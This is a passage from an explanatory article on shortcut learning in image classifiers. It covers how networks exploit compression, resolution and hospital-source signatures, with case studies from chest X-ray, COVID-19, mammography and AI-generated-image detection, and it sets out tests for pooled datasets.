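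Even 0.18 bits is small compared with the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three equally likely datasets. But a classifier with 66.1% accuracy, such as the one given the captions, would provide only about 0.32 bits if it made each kind of mistake equally often. So ten clusters may provide more than half as much information as that classifier's answers.

The check makes it unlikely that the YCD datasets differ in a few large blocks of content, as A and B do in the example. It is weak evidence about finer differences, since ten groups is very few for general web images. Girrbach and Akata used 100 topics to compare such collections, and the detector in Zeng and colleagues' object-box test recognised more than 1,200 kinds of object. A fairer test would use hundreds of clusters and report mutual information directly.

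### What both sets of results support

The textures show that the networks respond to native resolution, so high accuracy alone is poor evidence of a difference in content. Zeng and colleagues, including Liu, named resolution and compression as possible shortcuts in 2024. However, a high score doesn't require differences in resolution. Accuracy is about 66% using only the content that fits in a paragraph, and about 78% using images of 64 by 64 pixels, which have lost most of those differences.

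Some of the gap between 66% and 78% probably comes from content that a caption leaves out, such as the exact layout of a scene, and some may come from surviving compression marks or colour handling. The 77.4% accuracy after the autoencoder is ambiguous in the same way.

The 64-pixel result is strong evidence against Saleknia and Sabokrou's claim that resolution is the main driver of accuracy, if the claim means that networks would do badly without resolution cues. The claim could still be true if it means that a network trained on ordinary images uses resolution more than content, because networks often learn an easy cue even when a harder one would do nearly as well. Neither side has measured how much a trained network relies on resolution when it classifies real photographs.

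### Experiments that could decide

One useful experiment would match the datasets on native resolution and compression. For every CC image, it would include a YFCC image and a DataComp image with the same height, width and JPEG setting, so that neither resolution nor compression could help identify the source. If a network trained on enough of these images still scored around 80%, the resolution account would be wrong for them. If accuracy fell to around 65%, the difference would have come from resolution or compression.

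Matching on resolution could also change the content of the datasets. Since CC has no small images, matching would remove all of DataComp's small ones, perhaps including many icons and thumbnails. A drop in accuracy could then come from the change in content. The experimenter could check for this by classifying captions of the matched images. If accuracy on the captions was about the same as before matching, the selection probably removed little of the content difference.

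A much easier experiment would be to classify images from their height and width alone, with no pixels. The result would be an upper limit on the accuracy possible from size alone, since traces of an image's original size cannot contain more information about that size than the exact numbers do. If accuracy were only 55%, size alone could not explain 84.7%. A score of 80% would make resolution a much more plausible explanation, although it would not prove that networks can recover the sizes from resized pixels. Exact dimensions may also identify a dataset better than anything a network could detect, for example if one website saves all its pictures at the same width, so the experiment should include a second test with sizes rounded to the nearest 50 or 100 pixels.

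Saleknia and Sabokrou have the measurements for a version of this second test, because they plotted the average of height and width for every dataset. At each size, the best guess is the dataset with the highest curve. They did not report how often that guess would be right, and nobody appears to have published either experiment for YCD.

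## Do models trained to recognise objects use processing traces as shortcuts?

A signature that identifies a dataset can become a shortcut for another task only if it also predicts that task's labels. For example, if every website had equal numbers of cats and dogs, heavy compression could reveal which website a picture came from but would not help a model tell the animals apart.

This can happen within a single dataset, because people photograph and publish different subjects in different ways. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues looked for such links in ImageNet and LAION and tested whether networks exploit them. The same team had earlier found traces of processing and cameras in the features of visual encoders, but could not establish what made the encoders sensitive to them.

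### How well compression predicts the object

Stojnić and colleagues treated each combination of JPEG quality and chroma subsampling in ImageNet as a category. They then measured how strongly these categories were associated with the object classes, using Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n · min(r − 1, c − 1))).

Here n is the number of images, r is the number of compression settings, and c is the number of object classes. χ² is the sum, over all pairings of a setting with a class, of the squared difference between the actual and expected numbers of images, divided by the expected number. The expected number is how many images the pairing would contain if setting and class were unrelated. V is 0 if there is no association and 1 if an image's class completely determines its compression.

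For example, a dataset might have 100 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, with 60 of the cat pictures and 40 of the dog pictures heavily compressed. If compression and animal were unrelated, each of the four combinations of animal and compression would contain 50 pictures. Each actual count differs from this by 10, so χ² is 4 × 10²/50 = 8 and V is √(8/200) = 0.2. Guessing "cat" for every heavily compressed picture and "dog" for the rest would be right 60% of the time.

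V was 0.047 for ImageNet-1K and 0.067 for ImageNet-21K, the full collection. Both values are low, and part of each is probably due to chance, because random variation makes V slightly positive even for unrelated variables. Chance alone would give a V of about 0.03 for ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and about 1.28 million images, and about 0.04 for ImageNet-21K. Stojnić and colleagues do not mention correcting for this, but ImageNet-21K would still have the higher value after a correction.

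They then compared published networks of four designs, each in two versions, one trained on ImageNet-1K and the other on ImageNet-21K. Linear probes measured how much information about processing and cameras the features contained. A distraction score measured how much this information interfered with object recognition. If a network recognises 80% of objects when the labelled images of the right class share the test image's compression, and 77% when the images of the wrong classes share it, its distraction score is 3 percentage points. A similar score for cameras uses the paired photographs of the same scene.

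The networks trained on ImageNet-21K had more of this information in their features and higher distraction scores. We would expect this if stronger correlations make networks more sensitive, but ImageNet-21K also has far more images and finer categories. Telling similar species apart may require attention to fine detail regardless of how the images were compressed.

### Linking compression to class on purpose

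To isolate the effect of the correlation, Stojnić and colleagues created it themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings (11 quality levels from 75 to 95, each with two kinds of chroma subsampling) and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet-1K class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and otherwise one of the 22 at random.

At p = 20%, about 24% of the images in a class have the class's own setting, and each other setting accounts for less than 4%. Cramér's V is roughly equal to p in this design. Even at p = 100%, an image's compression setting only narrows the candidates from a thousand classes to the around 45 that share it.

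They trained a ResNet-50 on each of seven versions of the dataset, with p ranging from 0 to 100%. All seven contained the same pictures and about the same number of images at each setting, so only the link between setting and class varied. The comparison is therefore much better controlled than the one between ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K.

On ordinary test images, weak correlations did not noticeably reduce object accuracy, but stronger ones reduced it increasingly. Stojnić and colleagues also made matched test images, recompressed by the same rule as the training images. Accuracy on these rose with p, because compression narrowed down the possible classes as it had in training.

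Ordinary held-out images usually resemble the matched case because they come from the same collection as the training images. A shortcut can therefore raise a model's test score and go unnoticed.

The networks also became sensitive to settings that nobody had manipulated. Linear probes identified JPEG settings only slightly better than chance at p = 0, and improved as p rose. They also became more accurate for resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, and distraction scores rose too. A network that learns to detect compression evidently learns about fine detail in general, which makes other traces easier to read from its features.

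The pattern held for two sizes of vision transformer, and when the experiment used 13 levels of resizing instead of compression. In another version, Stojnić and colleagues linked every image in some classes to a setting and assigned settings at random in the other classes. This seemed to affect the networks more than linking the same proportion of images in every class.

### What happens inside the network

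A ResNet-50 processes an image in five successive blocks. Stojnić and colleagues trained probes on the output of each block to see where information about JPEG settings and resizing appeared. The probes could read this information easily after two blocks, whether the network had been trained on ordinary ImageNet or on images with a strong link between compression and class. They could read it even more easily after the third block.

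After that, the information became harder to read in the deeper blocks of the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but easier in those of the other network. The second network also retained information about resizing, although its training images had no artificial link between resizing and class. A trace is unlikely to persist to a network's last block unless it helps with the task.

Plots of the final features were consistent with this. The researchers took images from two classes and saved each one at two compression settings. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the features grouped mostly by class. In a network trained at p = 100%, the classes were almost completely mixed and the features grouped by compression setting.

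### Camera settings in LAION

LAION has captions rather than object classes, and about 40 million images in its cleaned English portion still have camera tags. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and compared camera settings across them. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, as expected when photographers stand far from the players. Pictures of weddings and eyewear differed in aperture, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time.

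The researchers varied this correlation by selecting images. They grouped images by their combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and ISO setting, and made three subsets of 6.4 million images:

- The baseline was a random sample, with a V of 0.255 between topics and camera settings.
- For the stronger correlation, they kept only images from the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396.
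- For the weaker correlation, they reduced every topic within a combination to the size of its rarest topic, which lowered V to 0.166.

They then trained CLIP-style models from scratch on each subset. Models trained on the stronger correlation consistently had the highest distraction scores, and those trained on the weaker one tended to have the lowest. Models trained on the weaker correlation were also the best at recognising objects, and those trained on the stronger one were the worst. The probes gave less conclusive results.

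This supports the ImageNet findings, but the evidence is less clear because the three subsets contain different pictures. They had broadly similar proportions of each topic, but the selection could have made them differ in other ways. Camera settings also have visible effects. For example, a wide aperture blurs the background, and a network that associates blurred backgrounds with weddings is using something people can see too.

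### Is correlation the only cause?

Stojnić and colleagues also trained networks on pictures of the ImageNet classes made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. They saved every picture with the same high-quality JPEG settings, so the final compression could not be linked to class. Probes on the networks' features still identified JPEG settings with 29.9% accuracy, compared with 16.7% by chance. The distraction score was 2.0 percentage points for compression and 6.1 for resizing, comparable to the scores of networks trained on real ImageNet images.

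They suggest that the generator reproduced traces correlated with subject matter in its own training images. Another possibility is that a network trained on uniformly compressed images never learns to ignore differences in compression. At p = 0, the training images had a random mix of 22 settings, from which a network could learn to ignore those differences. Too little variety might therefore explain part of the sensitivity of networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, but it cannot explain why sensitivity rose with p, because the mix of settings stayed about the same.

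### Why networks learn such cues

A network may rely on traces of compression instead of recognising the object. One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training methods to find simple rules even when more complex ones would work as well or better.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained four standard networks on images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a small photograph in the other. In one class the digit was 0 and the photograph showed a car, and in the other the digit was 1 and the photograph showed a truck. The photographs alone were enough for 95.4% accuracy, but the networks used only the digits. Shuffling the photographs among the images had no effect on the networks' answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

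The digits were a perfect cue, so ignoring the photographs did not reduce accuracy on this test. In another experiment, on artificial numerical data, Shah and colleagues used a simple cue that could give at most 95% accuracy and complex cues that could each give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple cue alone and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed that cue, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

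In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They made images of a circle and a square whose colours both gave information about the label. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable cue. In related experiments on numerical data, linear models had little bias towards the more available cue. Networks with nonlinear layers had more, and the bias increased with depth.

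Compression leaves marks across the whole picture, while the object may fill only a small part of it. By Hermann and colleagues' reasoning, this should make compression highly available, although they did not test compression. JPEG information also appears early inside ResNet-50, which suggests that it is easy to extract. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut was more available to a network when it was more strongly correlated with the true label.

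### Does more training data help?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network will switch from one cue to another. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Leaving out a term that is the same for every rule, the length is

L + N · D.

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. A simple rule has a small L, but a more accurate rule has a smaller D and is better once N is large enough. Suppose a shortcut has L = 1,000 and D = 0.5, while a rule based on the object has L = 11,000 and D = 0.1. The second rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe but needs 0.4 fewer bits per label, so it is better above 25,000 examples.

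More data can therefore help a network abandon a simple shortcut. But it can also make a complicated shortcut worth learning. If labels are distributed differently across sources, the most accurate rule uses both the object and the source:

p(y | x) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) p(e | x).

Here x is the image, y its label and e its source. A dataset classifier estimates the last factor, p(e | x), which is the probability that the image came from a given source. A network that learns this rule has learned dataset classification as part of another task. Its predictions may fail on images from a new source.

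Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. They gave the digits colours that partly predicted the answer, and added small watermark patterns that differed by source. In one set-up, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the digit's shape when they had more. In the other, they relied on shape when the dataset was small and switched to the watermarks when it was larger. Across the experiments, the dataset sizes at which networks switched correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976.

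The images were small and artificial, and the theory assumes that each rule uses separate cues, but networks can combine several. If the theory also holds for web photographs, collecting more of them will not reliably remove shortcuts based on an image's source.

### Removing the traces during training

Ramos and colleagues suggested that strong data augmentation makes encoders less sensitive to processing. Stojnić and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet-1K images. Their standard training already used RandAug, and removing individual image changes from it often increased sensitivity. Adding random blur noticeably reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. Combining blur with random colour changes and greyscale conversion greatly reduced both.

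DINOv2's training already includes these three changes. It also uses no object labels or captions, so the model gets no direct benefit from a correlation between compression and class. But Stojnić and colleagues suggest that processing traces can still help such an encoder recognise that two altered views come from the same picture.

### Removing the traces afterwards

Retraining a large encoder is expensive, so they also developed a remedy for finished ones. It leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a linear layer that transforms its features. To train this layer, they recompressed ImageNet images with known JPEG settings and alternated between two steps:

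1. They trained a linear classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the transformed features, while keeping the new layer fixed.
2. They fixed the classifier and trained the new layer to make its predictions as uncertain as possible.

The second step also pushed apart the features of images with the same JPEG setting, so that compression would no longer make images seem similar. A third requirement kept the transformed features close to the originals, to preserve information about objects. The researchers repeated both steps ten times. This is called adversarial training because the classifier and the layer are trained for opposite objectives.

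The layer reduced sensitivity to processing traces in image-text, supervised and self-supervised encoders. Although it was trained using only JPEG settings, it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on visible shortcuts, in which suppressing one shortcut made others stronger. Processing traces may behave differently because many affect the same fine detail.

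The table compares the two remedies directly for ResNet-50. Its first three numeric columns show how accurately probes identified each attribute, and the next three show distraction scores in percentage points.

| Remedy | JPEG probe (%) | Resizing probe (%) | Manufacturer probe (%) | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction | Camera distraction | Object accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
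| None | 37.3 | 63.4 | 23.8 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| Augmentation | 30.7 | 53.1 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 56.1 | 19.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 46.9 | 18.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

The remedies worked about equally well and complemented each other. Even when they were combined, the probes still scored above the chance levels of 16.7%, 33.3% and 11.1%, but the traces interfered much less with object recognition. The remedies lowered object accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. For the larger pretrained encoders, Stojnić and colleagues report that the added layer maintained or slightly improved accuracy.

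Removing the traces is not always desirable, since sensitivity to them also helps encoders detect generated images.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image

If networks rely on processing traces, removing them should help most on images where the usual correlations no longer hold. Stojnić and colleagues found that the extra augmentation improved ResNet-50 on three variants of the ImageNet test. ImageNet-C contains photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects, ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and toys, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

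| Test | Standard training (%) | With extra augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 44.2 | 45.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 26.4 | 30.0 |

These gains may have little to do with processing traces. Training on greyscale and recoloured pictures teaches a network to rely less on the usual colours, which helps it recognise sketches whether or not it had been using processing traces. Wang et al. (2025), in *Do ImageNet-Trained Models Learn Shortcuts?*, found another kind of shortcut in ImageNet models, based on particular wave patterns that mostly correspond to texture. These shortcuts also hurt performance on renditions, but they can come from what a picture shows, such as the texture of an animal's coat.

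The added layer gives better evidence, because its training varied only the compression. It improved results on the three tests in many cases, sometimes considerably, and helped most with the most sensitive encoders, the image-text models and supervised ConvNeXts. It sometimes made less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2 worse, perhaps because they had little trace information to remove, so the layer mainly disturbed useful features.

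### How large is the effect in ordinary datasets?

The controlled experiment shows that networks can learn compression as a shortcut, but the large losses in accuracy came from correlations much stronger than those in ImageNet. Since V roughly equals p in that experiment, ImageNet-1K's V of 0.047 corresponds to a p of less than 5%. Correlations that weak caused no noticeable loss on ordinary test images.

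The distraction scores for ordinary ResNet-50 are also modest, at 2.7 percentage points for compression. The average loss in normal use is probably smaller, because compression would seldom point to the wrong class in every real test image.

The V of 0.255 for camera settings in LAION is much higher than the ImageNet values, but they cannot be compared directly because the LAION figure combines four camera attributes and uses topics instead of object classes. Stojnić and colleagues also did not measure how much accuracy a model trained on all of LAION loses because of the correlation.

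V can also be low even when a few classes are strongly affected. With a thousand equally large classes and 22 equally common settings, V would be about 0.045 if two classes had completely predictable compression and the other 998 had no link to it. A network could make serious mistakes on those two classes with almost no effect on its average accuracy. Finding such cases would require measuring the correlation and the errors separately for each class.

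## What goes wrong when the source of an image predicts its label?

A pooled dataset is a training set assembled from several sources. Medical researchers often pool images because a single hospital may have few cases of a disease. Training a detector of AI-generated images also requires pooled data, because real and generated pictures come from different places. If one source supplies most of the positive cases and another most of the negative ones, a model can score highly just by recognising the source.

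Suppose hospital A supplies 900 X-rays that show a disease and 100 that don't, while hospital B supplies 100 that do and 900 that don't. A model that can tell A from B but has learned nothing about the disease answers "disease" for every image from A and "no disease" for every image from B.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the disease | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Images without it | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
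| Diseased images classified correctly | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Other images classified correctly | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Measuring accuracy within each hospital doesn't reveal the problem, because always giving the more common answer is right 90% of the time. Measuring the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, all images get the same score, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

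In the pooled set, the AUC of a model that uses only the source is

AUC = ½ + (a − b)/2,

where a is the share of diseased images that come from A, and b is the share of the other images that come from A. Here a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, which gives 0.9. Held-out images from the same pool have the same link between hospital and disease, so testing on them cannot expose the model. At a third hospital, its answers would have nothing to do with the disease.

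### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this problem in 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The reported rate of pneumonia was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% in the NIH images and 1.0% in the Indiana ones. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the hospital's labels also included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

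A network trained to identify the hospital system correctly classified 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. Ranking the two hospitals' pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The formula above gives about the same value from the published pneumonia rates.

Zech and colleagues then trained pneumonia detectors on each hospital's images and on both together.

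| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The detector trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but within each hospital it did no better than a detector trained on that hospital alone. The pooled score is higher because it includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. In about 73% of the pairs compared, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly.

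The pooled detector had the highest AUC of the three detectors in Indiana, so pooling did not make it worse there. Pooling did harm because the AUC of 0.931 greatly overstated how well the detector would work elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

To isolate the effect of the pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below is the AUC that the formula gives for a model that uses only the hospital.

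| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | AUC on pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The detectors did better on the pooled test and worse in Indiana as the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the two scores were nearly the same. This is strong evidence that the detectors used the hospital as a shortcut, although the differences among the Indiana scores are uncertain.

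Metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray helped the network recognise the hospital, but the network did not need them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the markers would therefore not have stopped the network from recognising the hospital.

The same problem can arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

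### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They also built a second dataset, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain.

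The detector trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on the second. The detector trained on the second had 0.995 on its own held-out images and 0.70 on the first. So taking both classes from one region did not prevent the problem. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

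A drop like this could also occur if the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently. Images in published papers probably show clear signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient's lungs may look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop persisted.

The researchers then changed suspected cues directly. X-rays carry a marker that shows the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the sources. Replacing the marker in one negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray raised the detector's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping other patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the predicted probability, because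 patients' positions differed between the sources.

The detectors may also have learned some real signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive, it made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also altered markers and image borders. They conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from recognising the disease. The exact share is uncertain because they did not measure how much of the detectors' remaining performance on the other dataset came from shortcuts that also worked there.

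### Hospital signatures in newer medical encoders

Many medical systems now use large encoders trained by other teams, often on images from many hospitals. These encoders still represent the source of each image. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested encoders for microscope images of tissue by predicting each image's medical centre from the three images with the most similar features. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) reviews such tests, including one in which all ten pathology encoders represented the centre strongly. Later work extended this finding to 20 encoders and 34 centres. Processing the images did not remove the hospital signatures.

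An encoder's features may carry the signature of a site even without training. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) ran the same probes on an untrained model and on the raw images, and could predict the site of a brain scan from these too. Measured differences between the patients did not explain this. High accuracy at predicting the hospital is therefore weak evidence of what an encoder learned in training unless one compares it with these controls.

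A mammography study found that pooling datasets can make a classifier worse, though the reason is not entirely clear. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on an encoder's features, using breast images from a Canadian screening programme. To get more positive cases, they added images from one or both of two public datasets, which contained biopsy-confirmed abnormalities but no normal exams. The AUC on Canadian test images fell from 0.737 with Canadian training images alone to 0.644 or 0.640 with one external dataset added, and to 0.620 with both.

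The same encoder's features correctly identified the dataset of origin for between 98.8% and 100% of each dataset's images, even after identical processing that included cropping every image to the breast and blacking out the background. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the added cases drew the classifier towards detecting the source instead of the disease.

Another of their results does not fit this explanation well. The classifiers had an AUC of only about 0.65 on a test that mixed Canadian negatives with Canadian and external positives. If they had relied on the source, they should have ranked the external images above nearly all the negatives, which would have given a very high AUC unless the test contained few external images. Another possible cause of the decline is that every training batch had exactly 20 positive images. External cases far outnumbered the Canadian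 positives, so the classifiers may have seen much less of the subtle findings they needed to recognise. Raising the number of positives per batch, so that the Canadian ones appeared as often as before, would help separate the two explanations.

### Brain scans and harmonisation

Researchers who combine brain scans from several studies also use dataset classification to check for differences between them. According to Saleknia and Sabokrou, Wachinger and colleagues identified which dataset a brain MRI scan came from with 71.5% accuracy. They then harmonised the data (adjusted it to remove differences between sites), which reduced the differences between datasets while preserving biological variation among the people scanned.

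A common form of harmonisation adjusts the average and spread of each measurement, such as the volume of a brain region, to match across sites. This can leave other differences in place. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) tried a simple version on microscope slides of stomach tissue, subtracting each hospital's average from the features of its slides. A nearest-neighbour classifier named the right hospital for 91.0% of slides before this step and 70.9% afterwards. Always naming the largest hospital would have been right for 52%.

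Harmonisation can also remove the signal of interest if the source predicts the label. Suppose a measurement is 1 in every diseased patient and 0 in everyone else. Its average is 0.9 in hospital A and 0.1 in hospital B from the first table. After subtracting these averages, a diseased patient in A has a value of 0.1 and a patient without the disease in B has −0.1. The difference between these two most common kinds of patient has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, although the original measurement separated patients with and without the disease perfectly. An analyst can allow for the diagnosis when estimating the difference between sites, but only if the sites have enough patients with and without the disease.

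### Detectors of AI-generated images

The problem is often most extreme in datasets for training detectors of generated images, because the real and generated images come from entirely different sources. *Fake or JPEG?* examined GenImage, which combines real photographs from ImageNet with images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEGs of many sizes, mostly saved at quality 96. The generated images are uncompressed, and each generator produces a single size, from 128 by 128 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

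The study showed that detectors treated compression as a sign that a picture was real. To test whether detectors also relied on size, the researchers first removed the difference in compression from the training images. A detector trained on 128-pixel pictures from the generator BigGAN then recognised most real photographs as real, but did worse on very small ones. A detector trained on 1,024-pixel pictures from Midjourney did worse on large real photographs. Each detector had evidently learned to associate its generator's picture size with generated images.

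The researchers then trained detectors on images matched in both respects. They compressed the generated pictures to quality 96 and used only real photographs with that quality and roughly the same size. They also took equal numbers of real and generated images from each ImageNet category. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across all generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a Swin-T, a small transformer. For these tests, they also compressed the generated test images to quality 96.

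Accuracy did fall in some cases. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 percentage points on pictures from Wukong, a generator that also produces 512-pixel images. The shared size had probably inflated the earlier score.

Matching size and compression still leaves other differences. For example, Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, so a detector might distinguish the style of LAION from that of ImageNet, which would be another form of dataset classification. Newer datasets therefore match the content of real and generated images more closely. *REALIS* (2026) contains 1.43 million images and covers 42 generators, and each generated picture comes from a prompt based on a real one.

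Another approach is to rebuild a real photograph with an image generator's autoencoder. The copy has the same content and size as the original but contains marks of the generator. In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that the copies also had more fine detail than the real photographs, because JPEG compression had removed detail from the originals and the autoencoder put some back. One detector recognised 93% of the copies as generated, but far fewer after the researchers removed some of the copies' finest detail.

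Chen and colleagues corrected this by replacing the finest detail in each copy with the original's, then blending the two images in random proportions. A detector trained on such pairs did 7.2% better than earlier ones on images collected from the web. The method assumes that the marks of an autoencoder resemble those of complete generators. It may also discard real evidence, because some generators may leave their marks in the finest detail.

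### Demonstrations for robots

The same problem can affect robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A policy may learn from demonstrations pooled from several laboratories. Suppose one laboratory recorded only drawers being opened at a white bench, and another recorded only cups being lifted from a wooden table. The colour of the furniture then predicts the right movement, so the policy could ignore the instruction.

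Such a policy would do well on held-out demonstrations from both laboratories. But if asked to lift a cup from the white bench, it might reach for a drawer instead. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help. The laboratories would need to record both tasks in both settings, so that the setting no longer predicted the movement.

### Tests for a pooled dataset

The quickest test is to predict the label from the name of the source alone and compare the result with the model's score, as Zech and colleagues did with their 0.861. If the two scores are close, the model may have learned little beyond how to recognize the source. However, the test covers only the sources that someone has recorded. In Mount Sinai's data, the hospital's name would not have revealed the difference between the wards and the emergency department.

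A model can use an image's source as a shortcut only if the source predicts the label and the model can recognise the source from the image. Dataset classification tests the second condition. In medicine, networks can nearly always recognise the source, so the result is rarely informative. It also doesn't show whether a model trained to find a disease uses the source.

Scoring the model separately within each source is almost as easy. This lowers the AUC from 0.9 to 0.5 in the first table, and from 0.931 to 0.805 in one source and 0.733 in the other in Zech and colleagues' data. Separate scoring is impossible if a source has only one class, as with the COVID-19 datasets. It also misses shortcuts that work within a source, such as a scanner that one hospital uses mainly for its sickest patients.

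A stricter test is to leave one source out of training entirely and test the model on it. This comes closest to using the model at a new hospital, but a model that uses no shortcut may still score lower because the new patients are harder to diagnose or the training images weren't varied enough. Torralba and Efros's car classifiers lost about half their average precision on other datasets, even though their labels did not depend on the source. A model that does use a shortcut may also pass the test if the shortcut works in the new source. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets, and a model could use either one if it is linked to the disease in both sources.

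Balancing the labels within each source breaks the link between them. In the first table, one could keep 100 images with the disease and 100 without from each hospital. The hospital would then no longer predict the label, but only 400 of the 2,000 images would remain. Giving the rarer combinations of hospital and label more weight in training avoids discarding images, but the model then depends heavily on a few of them. Balancing also doesn't remove other links between the hospital and the disease. For example, one hospital's patients might have more advanced disease even if both hospitals supply equal numbers of cases.

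Balancing and weighting are impossible when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another. DeGrave and colleagues point out that methods that train a model to ignore the source also fail in this case, because ignoring the source would mean ignoring the label. The only solution is to collect the missing kind of image.

Processing all files identically removes differences that arose when the dataset was prepared. It can also correct misleading test results. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that heavy compression seemed to make one detector better at recognising the generated images in GenImage. When the researchers first saved every file at the same JPEG quality, the apparent gain halved. But earlier traces can survive, because an image that was already a JPEG has then been compressed twice and an uncompressed one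 only once. The source of the mammography images, like that of Dack and Dai's chest X-rays, remained almost perfectly recognisable. Making the encoder less sensitive to processing traces, as in *Invisible Shortcuts*, can reduce their influence but does not address differences between patients.

None of these tests shows which cue a model uses. DeGrave and colleagues tested that by swapping the markers. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, turned this kind of experiment into a standard procedure for detectors of generated images. If C(x) is the probability that the detector assigns to image x being generated, and T is a change such as compression, the score shift is

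Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x).

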